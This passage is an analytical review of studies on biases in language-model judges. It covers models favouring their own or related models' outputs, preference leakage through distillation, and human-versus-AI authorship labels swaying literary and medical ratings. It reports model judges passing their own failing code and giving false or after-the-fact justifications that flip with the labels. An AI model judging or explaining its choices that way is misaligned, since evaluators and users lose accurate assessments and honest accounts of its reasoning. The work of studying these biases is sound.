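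GPT-4 had the largest bias in the study, but the study couldn't test its perplexity explanation on GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. The size of GPT-4's bias is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its response, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one. The reported bias is the difference, 0.520. But people preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, leaving only 278 where they preferred the other one. If people carelessly rejected GPT-4's response in just 5% of the cases where it was better, about 100 of those 278 choices would be mistakes, and GPT-4 would have been right to disagree with them.

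Later evidence supports both explanations to some extent. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four families of open models. Each judge was given answers from its own family but never its own. Depending on the family, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from related judges than from unrelated ones. Adding human verdicts on answer quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items.

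The average log-probability per token was −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2) for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 (about 4) for other text. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference in predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but was still significant. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference. Models from one family may also have similar standards for a good answer, which would affect both what text is predictable to them and what text they prefer.

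*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found more support for recognition. Its judges decided whether a response met one requirement at a time, and on two benchmarks a program could check their verdicts. On a set of programming problems, nine open judges were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failing code as unrelated models' failing code when they recognised their own code, and 0.72 times as likely when they didn't. Perplexity showed no consistent pattern. On the other two benchmarks, the difference between recognised and unrecognised text was much smaller.

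Neither familiarity nor recognition explains all the results. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity should have made judges favour their own lists of story elements, but when names were hidden, this preference disappeared once they controlled for quality and severity and left out two judges. Familiarity also can't explain why a false label changes the score of an unchanged text. In the medical study, if judges favoured their own answers mainly because they recognised them, showing the names should have removed any doubt and strengthened the preference, but the preference weakened slightly. This argument assumes that the judges knew their own names, which isn't certain for recent models.

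### Relatives and students of the judge

A preference based on style or familiarity should extend to models that write like the judge. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this result can't separate a preference for a related model's answer from a preference for the judge's own, because the comparison includes both answers.

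Their averages still allow a rough separation of self-preference from family preference, because a judge's eight ranks always average 4.5. The reported figures imply that an answer's own author placed it at about 3.4 on average, the author's sibling model at 3.7 and judges from other families at 4.8. A judge therefore favoured its sibling's answers by about 1.2 positions and its own by about 1.4, so most of the apparent self-preference in this study is a preference for the judge's model family.

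Self-preference can even extend to models from other developers. Many developers train a new model (the "student") on answers written by an existing one, and the student may pick up the existing model's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour students trained on the judges' own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the student trained on GPT-4o's answers with the one trained on Gemini's.

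The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage across the two students.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. With GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1%, so leakage isn't inevitable. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training answers:

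| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers (different prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's style still affected the result after passing through two rounds of training. The bottom row suggests that a shared family name matters little if the models have changed enough.

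When the judges saw one response at a time, their accuracy at recognising their students' text was between 41% and 53%, about what guessing would give. But a small text classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses did contain traces of their teachers. This is a harder problem for benchmark designers than a visible name, because a student's name may not show its connection to the judge, and developers often don't publish what they trained a model on.

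### Gold judgments from uninvolved models

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the quality of the answers using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which had answers in the comparison. They call the three models' combined verdict a gold judgment. Their measure of bias, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgments give those answers.

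Using gold judgments as the baseline can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judgments gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means it slightly undervalued its own answers. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would seem to have favoured itself, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

The gold judgments also come from models, and they match human judgments more closely on overall win rates than on individual cases. On 100 pairs of answers, one model's win rate was 66% by the gold judgments and 63% by human annotators' judgments. The two sets of judgments agreed on 74 pairs. Chen and colleagues call this a high degree of consistency, but two judges with these win rates who chose independently would agree on about 54 pairs.

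More importantly, a DBG score can be high without any favouritism. Suppose a very small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but the model judges so poorly that it picks at random. It will give itself a win rate of about 50%, which makes its DBG score about 42 points. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest judge they tested, and 2.1 for the 14B version. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but the smallest judge may have been guessing.

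### Votes for equally wrong answers

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated guessing from favouritism. They begin by splitting a judge's bias into two kinds of error:

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is actually better. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own answer is better. The first term therefore measures votes that the judge's answers got but didn't deserve, and the second measures votes that they deserved but didn't get.

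Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons (Acc = 0.6), and it votes for them with probability 0.9 when they are better and 0.4 when they are worse. Then

Bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

A direct count gives the same result, since the judge votes for itself 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time but should win 60%. The two terms have opposite signs, so a judge can make many errors of both kinds and still have zero bias. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

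An ILSP of 0.4 may overstate a judge's favouritism, because it is measured on questions that the judge got wrong, or at least answered less well than its rival. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is correct. To find out how much of the 0.4 comes from this, the researchers replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and leave the better answer in place, so the judge has no answer of its own to favour. If it votes for the other model's wrong answer with probability 0.36, the excess for its own answer is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04. The 0.36 reflects how hard the question is to judge.

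They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. According to the body of the paper, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier findings stay significant, "covering 89.6%" of the total. This could mean that the surviving results contain most of the self-preference, which is nearly the opposite claim.

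The published results confirm the version in the body of the paper. They list the ILSP and the excess for 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In the 50 combinations that don't use news summaries, the excess is on average 89.6% smaller than the ILSP. The excess is still significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations (52%).

The 89.6% is a simple average over very different judges, some of which raise it a lot. On one set of multiple-choice questions, for example, Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 18.7% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 31.3% of the time, which counts as a 167% reduction. In the 28 combinations where a significant excess remains, the average reduction is about 75% and the average excess is about 10 percentage points.

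### The preference that remains

The remaining excess is mostly in the larger judges. The next table shows it in percentage points for six sizes of Qwen2.5, each judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B on the same general requests.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
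| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge was indeed guessing, since it voted for its own worse answers half the time and for other models' worse answers equally often. The 32B judge voted for its own worse answers 22.3% of the time and for other models' worse answers 10.4% of the time. So the larger Qwen judges make fewer errors in their own favour, but a larger share of those errors comes from a preference for their own answers. For the 32B judge, uncertainty explains less than half of the votes for its own worse answers, far below 89.6%.

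The same trend appears on the multiple-choice questions, where the excess rises from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for the 72B version and reaches 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. These judges are all several generations old, so if the trend has continued, the average of 89.6% understates how much of a current judge's self-preference is real.

Results for GPT-5, a newer judge, offer some support for this. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' code. Models that code well make subtler mistakes, which could explain part of the gap. But on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's, depending on the other model. Even this may not be favouritism in the ordinary sense. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when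 writing the code, it may well misread it the same way when checking it, and the wrong output will look right.

Roytburg and colleagues tried to rule out something similar by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and their results barely changed. Their control is weaker on tasks without a right answer, where "equally wrong" means only that uninvolved models preferred a third answer to both. One of the two may have lost by much more than the other.

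When the control was applied to the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries. This seems to weaken the evidence for self-preference on these summaries, and so leaves less for self-recognition to explain, but it doesn't show that the two judges were biased against their own work. The substitutes for GPT-4 included newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, which may have written better summaries even when they lost. Also, GPT-5, which is from the same model family as both judges, decided which summaries were worse.

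The excess also doesn't show why a judge prefers its own wrong answer. The judge may recognise the answer as its own, or it may give higher scores to familiar text or to its own style.

### Answer quality in the medical study

In the medical study, all eight judges rank the same answer, so its quality can't by itself explain a gap between the ranking from the model that wrote it and the rankings from the others. But the study can't show which ranking is right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded review by physicians, so a judge's high ranking of its own answer could be correct. Across all 620 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. If physicians agreed with Sol, the gap of nearly three positions would reflect accurate judgment by Sol rather than bias.

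That defence can't work for all eight judges. In any correct ranking of eight answers, the positions average 4.5, but the judges ranked their own answers at 3.4 on average. However physicians eventually rank the answers, the judges placed their own about 1.1 positions too high on average. (The reported bias is slightly larger, at 1.22, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down.) The only remaining objection is that no single correct ranking exists, which is plausible for answers of similar quality but less so for a gap of three positions.

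Guessing can't explain most of the bias either. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average. A little randomness could therefore account for the small bias of Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers the other judges placed near the bottom, by moving them up. But it would move the answers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra down. The other judges already placed these two models' answers above the middle, at about 2.0 and 3.7, and the models themselves placed them higher still, at 1.0 and 1.4.

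The overall preference is therefore better established than the figure for any one judge. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once in each condition, so the study doesn't measure how much the figures would vary if it were repeated. Someone deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 Sol as a medical judge would still need the physicians' rankings.

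## Literary passages labelled human or AI, judged by people and by models

Showing the authors' names hardly changed how much the medical judges favoured their own answers, but all of those names belonged to models. Labelling a text as written by a person or an AI can matter much more. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how such labels affected people and models judging the same literary passages. They first released the study in October 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

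### Thirty of Queneau's exercises in style

The passages come from *Exercices de style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A young man with a long neck complains on a crowded bus that another passenger keeps jostling him. Two hours later, a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat.

Haverals and Martin took 30 of these exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a haiku and a version in Cockney dialect. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plainest telling of the story, called "Notation", with a short instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a sonnet." They removed stray phrases like "Here is the rewritten version" but otherwise kept whatever GPT-4 produced.

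The judges read a short definition of the style and both versions, then chose the one that better matched the style. In the blind condition, the versions were called A and B. In the second, they carried correct labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the third, the experimenters swapped the labels.

Each of the 556 people judged five styles in one condition, so nobody saw a passage under two different labels. The 13 models judged every pair three times in each condition. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to releases from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's version.

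| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

For people, Cohen's h is

h = 2 arcsin(√0.615) − 2 arcsin(√0.478) = 1.803 − 1.527 = 0.28,

which is a little above what Cohen called small. The same calculation for the models gives 0.70, so Haverals and Martin conclude that models show the human bias in a form 2.5 times as strong.

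The last column measures the effect of two changes at once, because reversing the labels gives GPT-4's version the human label and takes it away from Queneau's. The share of choices that went to the passage labelled human may be easier to interpret. Averaged over the two labelled conditions, it was 57% for people and 67% for models. Neither group strongly preferred one actual author over the other. In the same average, which balances the labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55% of the time and models chose it 47% of the time.

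All 13 models favoured passages labelled human, with h ranging from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model made only about 90 choices per condition, so the standard error of each h is about 0.15. Llama 4 Maverick's result is therefore compatible with the 0.28 for human judges, but most of the others are clearly higher.

### Labels without Queneau's name

The original labels differ in more than whether the author is human or AI. One names a celebrated writer and his translator, while the other names a product and uses the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with differently worded labels, using only models as judges. In one of these tests, they also set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words.

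| Labels | GPT-4's version, correct labels | GPT-4's version, reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels at temperature zero | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

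The effect appeared with every rewording of the labels, even the one that described the AI favourably. The neutral labels reduced it by about a third, though Haverals and Martin call its size comparable to the original. This drop of 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since each condition had more than 1,100 choices. Most of the drop came from the correctly labelled condition, where GPT-4's version was chosen more often once the other version no longer carried Queneau's name.

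Even with neutral labels, a model may still have connected the "human-authored" version with Raymond Queneau. Every prompt, including the blind one, described the passages as adaptations of a story by him, so a model could infer that he wrote that version. Since Queneau invented the exercises, a judge has some reason to treat his version as the standard to match.

A second experiment avoids this problem because its labels named no specific author. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, asked four older models to rate three Italian children's stories that ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. The prompt attributed each story to a human, an AI or both together, and each model completed the questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label.

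The models rated the stories' beauty at 5.34 under the human label and 4.92 under the AI label, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the stories' chances of winning a literary prize at 3.09 under the human label and 2.35 under the AI label, on a scale from 1 to 5. Stories with the joint label scored in between, at 5.25 for beauty and 2.71 for prize chances. The labels made little difference to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story contained violence. Three stories are a small sample, but the judges rated them one at a time, so neither a forced choice nor a famous name can explain the result.

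### Fourteen models judging fourteen models' texts

Some peculiarity of GPT-4's writing might have made the labels unusually effective. For their second study, Haverals and Martin added GPT-4 to the 13 models and had all 14 write a version of each of the 30 exercises. Every model then judged every version against Queneau's under the same three conditions, producing 17,596 valid decisions.

The judges chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The 25.8-point difference between correct and reversed labels is smaller than in the first study but still large (h = 0.52). Leaving out each writer or judge in turn gave estimates between 23.6 and 27.1 points, so the difference hardly depended on any one model.

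Although the study collected many decisions, it compared all 420 AI versions with the same 30 human passages, by one author in one translation. It therefore shows that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4's prose, but not that the effect would be the same size with another human writer.

Each judge saw the same pair under both correct and reversed labels, so Haverals and Martin could also count how often a judge switched passages when the labels were reversed. This happened in 1,899 of 5,846 comparisons, or 32.5%. Given the average shift of 25.8 points, roughly 29% of comparisons moved towards the passage labelled human and 3% moved away from it, since the two shares must add up to about 32.5 and differ by about 25.8.

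A judge can penalise the AI label and still favour AI-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge scored stories without being told their source. It gave the AI-written stories much higher scores than the human ones, including perfect scores for originality, although human raters found the two groups largely equal. Hiding the labels from a judge with both biases would remove the penalty against AI authors but leave the bias towards their writing.

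Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned their preference for the human label in training. Developers reward models for answers that people prefer, which could teach the models to treat human work as the standard. AI writing may also often be mentioned alongside criticism in the training text. The study didn't test either explanation. It also doesn't support the suggestion that the bias is intrinsic to the transformer architecture, because the models share much of their training as well as that architecture.

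### A passage that should not contain the letter "e"

Most of the styles are matters of taste, but anyone can check a lipogram, which must leave out a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times, in "crowded", "tugged", "side", "unoccupied" and "lapels", and in the place names "Cour de Rome" and "gare Saint Lazare".

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's lipogram, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
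|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 38.7% | 18.2% |
| Models | 37.1% | 28.9% | 63.9% |

With a human label, the faulty version became the models' favourite. Some of their explanations excused the fault, as when Mistral Medium 3 preferred the version for being more readable. Others were false. GPT-4o Mini, for example, praised it for successfully omitting the letter. Language models' known weakness at spelling tasks may have kept some judges from noticing the violations, but it doesn't explain why the choices changed, because a judge that couldn't count letters would have had the same difficulty under either label.

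People showed no such leniency. According to Haverals and Martin, they consistently chose the version that followed the rule, whatever the label. But in the blind condition, 14 of 30 people chose the version that broke it. The drop from 38.7% to 18.2% is also uncertain, because it has a standard error of about 11 points and is the largest among the 30 styles, where some large drops would occur by chance. The safer conclusion is that a human label did not lead people to excuse the errors, though it remains uncertain whether it made them stricter.

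### Reasons that changed with the label

The models also had to explain each choice, and they often cited the same feature as a strength under one set of labels and a weakness under the other. Wright's Cockney version spells out the accent and is hard to read, while GPT-4's relies on slang such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 cases with correct labels and in 35 of 39 with reversed labels. They praised Wright's spelling as authentic when the labels were correct, but when the labels were reversed, Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

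Gemini 2.5 Flash made a plainer mistake with the haiku. When the labels were correct, it chose Queneau's haiku over Mistral Nemo's for its imagery and didn't mention syllables. When the labels were swapped, it chose Mistral Nemo's for keeping more closely to the five-seven-five syllable pattern. But Queneau's haiku follows that pattern exactly, and Mistral Nemo's, which has four lines, doesn't.

To find out how common such changes were, Haverals and Martin compared each judge's explanations for the same two passages under correct and reversed labels. Three newer models recorded the criteria in each explanation and the passage each criterion favoured, without being told which labels the judge had seen. A criterion counted as changing sides if it appeared in both explanations but favoured a different passage in each.

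| Criterion | Pairs of explanations that both used it | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and spelling | 5,056 | 31.4% |
| Following a formal rule | 1,204 | 30.1% |
| Fit with the genre | 2,854 | 28.6% |
| Natural voice | 1,364 | 25.4% |
| Novelty | 260 | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 1,057 | 9.0% |

Two people coded 98 of the pairs as a check. They agreed well on whether an explanation mentioned rules or clarity, but much less on natural voice and novelty, so the figures for those two criteria are less reliable.

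The rates near 30% add less evidence than they seem to, because the judges' choices reversed in 32.5% of pairs. Each model gave its verdict first and its reasons afterwards, and a model that has just picked the other passage will usually find something to praise in it. At least one criterion reversed in 96% of the pairs where the choice did, but in only about 1% of the pairs where the choice stayed the same. The explanations therefore can't show how a model reached its verdict, only how it justifies it.

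The models rarely changed which passage they called clearer when the labels were reversed, probably because Queneau's versions were often harder to follow, whichever label they carried. But the models cited clarity more often when the clearer passage was labelled human. Among the pairs of explanations that mentioned clarity, 43% did so only under reversed labels and 15% only under correct labels. A developer who read only one explanation would find a sensible reason that fitted the text, but couldn't tell that the model might not have given it under the other labels.

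### Did the models recognise Queneau?

*Exercices de style* is well known, and the models may have been trained on Wright's translation. Of the human judges, 8% had read the book and 69% had never heard of it. Excluding those who had read it barely changed the result, from 13.7 to 14.0 points. Haverals and Martin report no comparable check for the models.

Later models can identify authors from their prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well. Removing the labels from a test with Queneau's prose would not make the test blind for such a model.

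Recognition is unlikely to have produced the large label effect, though. A model that knew Queneau's passage would have had a reason to distrust a label crediting it to GPT-4 and would have been more likely to keep its original choice, making the measured effect smaller. The models in the experiment may also have been poor at spotting false labels. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, had a balanced accuracy of 55% at telling AI prose from human prose, where guessing gives 50%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

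A repeat of the experiment with late-2026 judges would test something slightly different, because many of them could probably tell that the reversed labels were false. We don't know whether they would follow the label or their own impression of the text.

### Do models amplify a human bias?

The models changed their choices more than people did, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It's less clear that this makes the models 2.5 times as biased as people.

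Part of the gap between models and people may come from the labels' wording. The neutral labels were tested only on models, where the effect was 23.1 points. If people's effect had stayed at 13.7 points with those labels, the models' effect would have been about 1.7 times as large. That is plausible, because people who had never heard of the book showed an effect of 13.4 points when the label named Queneau, so his fame doesn't seem to have mattered much to them.

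The forced choice may exaggerate the gap further, because the same label effect produces different win rates when judges' impressions vary by different amounts. Suppose a human label adds 0.3 points on a ten-point scale to every judge's score, whether the judge is a person or a model, and the two passages are equally good on average. If a judge's impression of the difference between the passages varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the passage labelled human wins about 67% of the time, as it did when models judged. If the standard deviation is 1.75 points, it wins about 57% of the time, as it did when people judged.

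In the blind condition, the share of models choosing GPT-4's version varied more between styles than the share of people did, with a standard deviation of about 29 points for models and about 20 for people. The models therefore also reacted more uniformly than people to the texts themselves. People may have had more varied tastes or given the task less attention, and either would weaken the measured effect of any label. The results suggest that this happened to some extent, but the experiment can't settle how much it matters because no person judged the same pair twice.

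Some people may also have overlooked the labels. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a study of short fiction, found that 14% of participants couldn't correctly recall what the author line had told them. If 14% of the people judging Queneau had ignored the labels, the effect among the rest would have been about 16 points, so such inattention explains only a little of the gap.

A larger problem with saying that models amplify the human bias is that the size of that bias varies between studies. Todasco and Cesare had 254 people rate one of two very short stories by Claude and found no reliable effect of the label. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. The 95% interval for the difference between the human and Claude labels runs from about −0.2 to +0.6. That range includes both zero and the 0.42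 points by which the AI label lowered models' beauty ratings of the Italian stories.

At the other extreme, *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, found that people favoured text labelled as human by a preference score of more than 30%. Participants compared rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. These figures can't be compared directly because the measures differ, but how people compare with models clearly depends on the task.

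In an experiment on news articles, the label's effect was no larger in language models than in people. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes this 2025 experiment by Cheong and colleagues, in which a line disclosing the help of AI tools slightly lowered an article's ratings from both human readers and two language models. That label was milder than "AI-generated", and the articles left less room for taste than literary passages do.

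The age of the models matters too. Popov's judges, models from late 2026, scored a text only about a tenth of a point lower when it carried an AI name, although they rated texts one at a time instead of choosing between two. Leysen and colleagues had six recent models review 150 conference papers in which only the statement about AI use varied. All six, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work than when it said no AI had been used. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference. Newer models therefore still show the human-authorship bias, but no study has yet compared them with people on the same texts and labels.

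## Human raters told that an AI, or a named AI, wrote the text

In the Queneau experiment, reversing the labels moved people's choices between literary passages by 13.7 percentage points. A label's effect on trust matters more when the text gives medical advice. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Label Effects*, on both people and model judges, using the two-by-two design with true and false labels.

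### Trust in answers to health questions

Human professionals wrote one set of answers to 150 health questions, and GPT-4o wrote another of similar length and format. Forty people, nearly all under 35, each read 12 questions with one answer to each. A label credited each answer to a human or to AI, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

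| | Shown as human-written | Shown as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals really wrote it | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o really wrote it | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The human label raised trust in the professionals' answers by 0.11 points and in GPT-4o's answers by 0.14. Overall, trust averaged 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label, a difference of about 3% of the scale's range.

The real author affected scores in the opposite direction from the label. GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62. By the paper's averages, this effect was nearly twice as large as the label effect, although the paper's text calls it the smaller of the two.

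The AI label removed about half of the lead that GPT-4o's answers had over the professionals' when both sets carried the same label. An experiment with only true labels would have hidden much of this effect. It would have compared 3.78 for GPT-4o's answers with 3.67 for the professionals', and a reader might have concluded that people don't mind an AI label.

The study did not score the answers for accuracy, so it can't show which label made people's trust better match the answers' accuracy. It is also unclear how the human label was worded, because the paper gives it as "Human Authored" in one place and "Human Professionals" in another. If participants saw the second version, some of the extra trust may have come from believing that medical experts wrote the answers.

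### Gaze, attention weights and a placebo

Eye tracking showed that participants fixated on the label more often when it named a human, and on the answer more often when the label named AI. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that people use a human label as a shortcut and check the content more closely under an AI label. But people may also reread an answer they already distrust, so the extra reading could be a result of lower trust as well as a cause.

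Eight model judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated answers on the same items. All eight gave higher trust scores to answers labeled as human, and the difference was significant in most cases. All eight also gave GPT-4o's answers higher trust scores than the professionals' answers. Both effects were in the same direction as in people.

The researchers then looked inside six open models at their attention weights, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They compared the label with the answer by

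log ratio = ln(attention per label token / attention per answer token).

If a 5-token label receives 10% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%, each label token gets 2% and each answer token gets 0.2%. The log of their ratio is ln(10), or about 2.3. This attention would count as "label-dominant" in the paper, even though the answer as a whole receives four times as much as the label. The log ratio was above zero in all six models and was higher under the human label than under the AI label. Human gaze showed a similar pattern.

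They measured the models' uncertainty by entropy, which uses the probability p(y) that the model gives to each score y from 1 to 5:

entropy = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

A model that gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. Entropy was generally higher under the AI label, but this may partly result from the label's effect on scores. If a judge is certain to give a 4 under the human label, and the AI label makes a 3 possible, its average score falls and its entropy rises.

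The researchers also gave the models a placebo label, a line in the same format with the word "TAG" in place of the source. The models' trust scores under the placebo were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, which suggests that the AI label lowered the scores more than the human label raised them. The researchers did not test the placebo on people, so the same may not be true of them.

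The placebo label also shows why attention weights are poor evidence of a cause. It often drew more attention than either real label, yet trust stayed close to its level under the human label. So a model can attend strongly to a label without trusting the answer less. Swapping the labels proves that they change the scores, but the attention weights can't show how, because they record where a model draws information from and not how that information affects the score. The researchers also measured the weights only in the last layer, and earlier layers may already have passed the label's meaning to other tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest deleting or moving the label's tokens and checking whether attention and trust change together.

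### Effort and attitudes in very short fiction

In Todasco and Cesare's preregistered experiment, readers gave the two stories Claude wrote similar average ratings whatever the label, but the label changed their estimates of how long the author had spent on a story. One label credited "J. Taylor", described as an American short fiction writer, and another credited Claude, described as an AI system specialised in creative writing. Readers estimated 148 minutes under Taylor's name, 75 minutes when there was no author line, and 6 minutes under Claude's name.

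These figures are geometric means, averages taken on a logarithmic scale to limit the influence of a few very large answers. The ordinary average under Taylor's name was 1,132 minutes, although half the readers said 120 minutes or less.

People often treat effort as a sign of quality, and readers who thought the story took longer to write also enjoyed it more. Among those who saw Claude's name, the correlation was 0.37. An AI label could reduce enjoyment by making the work look effortless, even if the label's other effects cancel the loss. An exploratory analysis of one story, *The Endless Summer*, fits this account. Compared with Taylor's name, Claude's name lowered enjoyment by an estimated 0.99 points out of 7 through perceived effort and raised it by an estimated 1.11 points in other ways. For the other story, *Firefly Summer*, the estimates were −0.61 through perceived effort and +0.05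 in other ways.

The study doesn't establish what the "other ways" were. Perhaps some readers expected little from an AI and were pleasantly surprised. The calculation also assumes that perceived effort changes enjoyment. Todasco and Cesare randomised the label but not the perceived effort, and a reader who enjoys a story may conclude that its author worked hard on it.

Attitudes to AI can hide a penalty in a similar way. Readers also rated how likely they were to recommend the story. For each standard deviation by which a reader was more positive about AI, this rating rose by 1.17 points under Claude's name but by only 0.39 under Taylor's. On average, Taylor's name had a lead of about 0.33 points, which is within the range of chance. If that lead applies to a reader with average views of AI, the expected lead for a reader one standard deviation less positive is

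0.33 + (1.17 − 0.39) ≈ 1.1 points.

For a reader one standard deviation more positive about AI, the same calculation gives a score about 0.45 points higher under Claude's name, although the paper treats the difference for such readers as having disappeared. A magazine whose readers mostly dislike AI could therefore see a clear penalty that would barely show up in a mixed sample.

The lack of an average effect is uncertain, partly because the study could easily have missed a small one. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered the author. They excluded 27% of those who read *Firefly Summer* under Taylor's name but only 12% of the rest, so the remaining groups were no longer purely random.

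### When liking a work makes people credit a human

The direction of causation is even harder to establish when people see no label and guess the author themselves. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, then named their favourite. AI had made 26 of the pictures.

Participants judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The researchers estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human". For example, if a person had a 50% chance of calling a picture human-made when it wasn't their favourite, the chance would be about 72% when it was.

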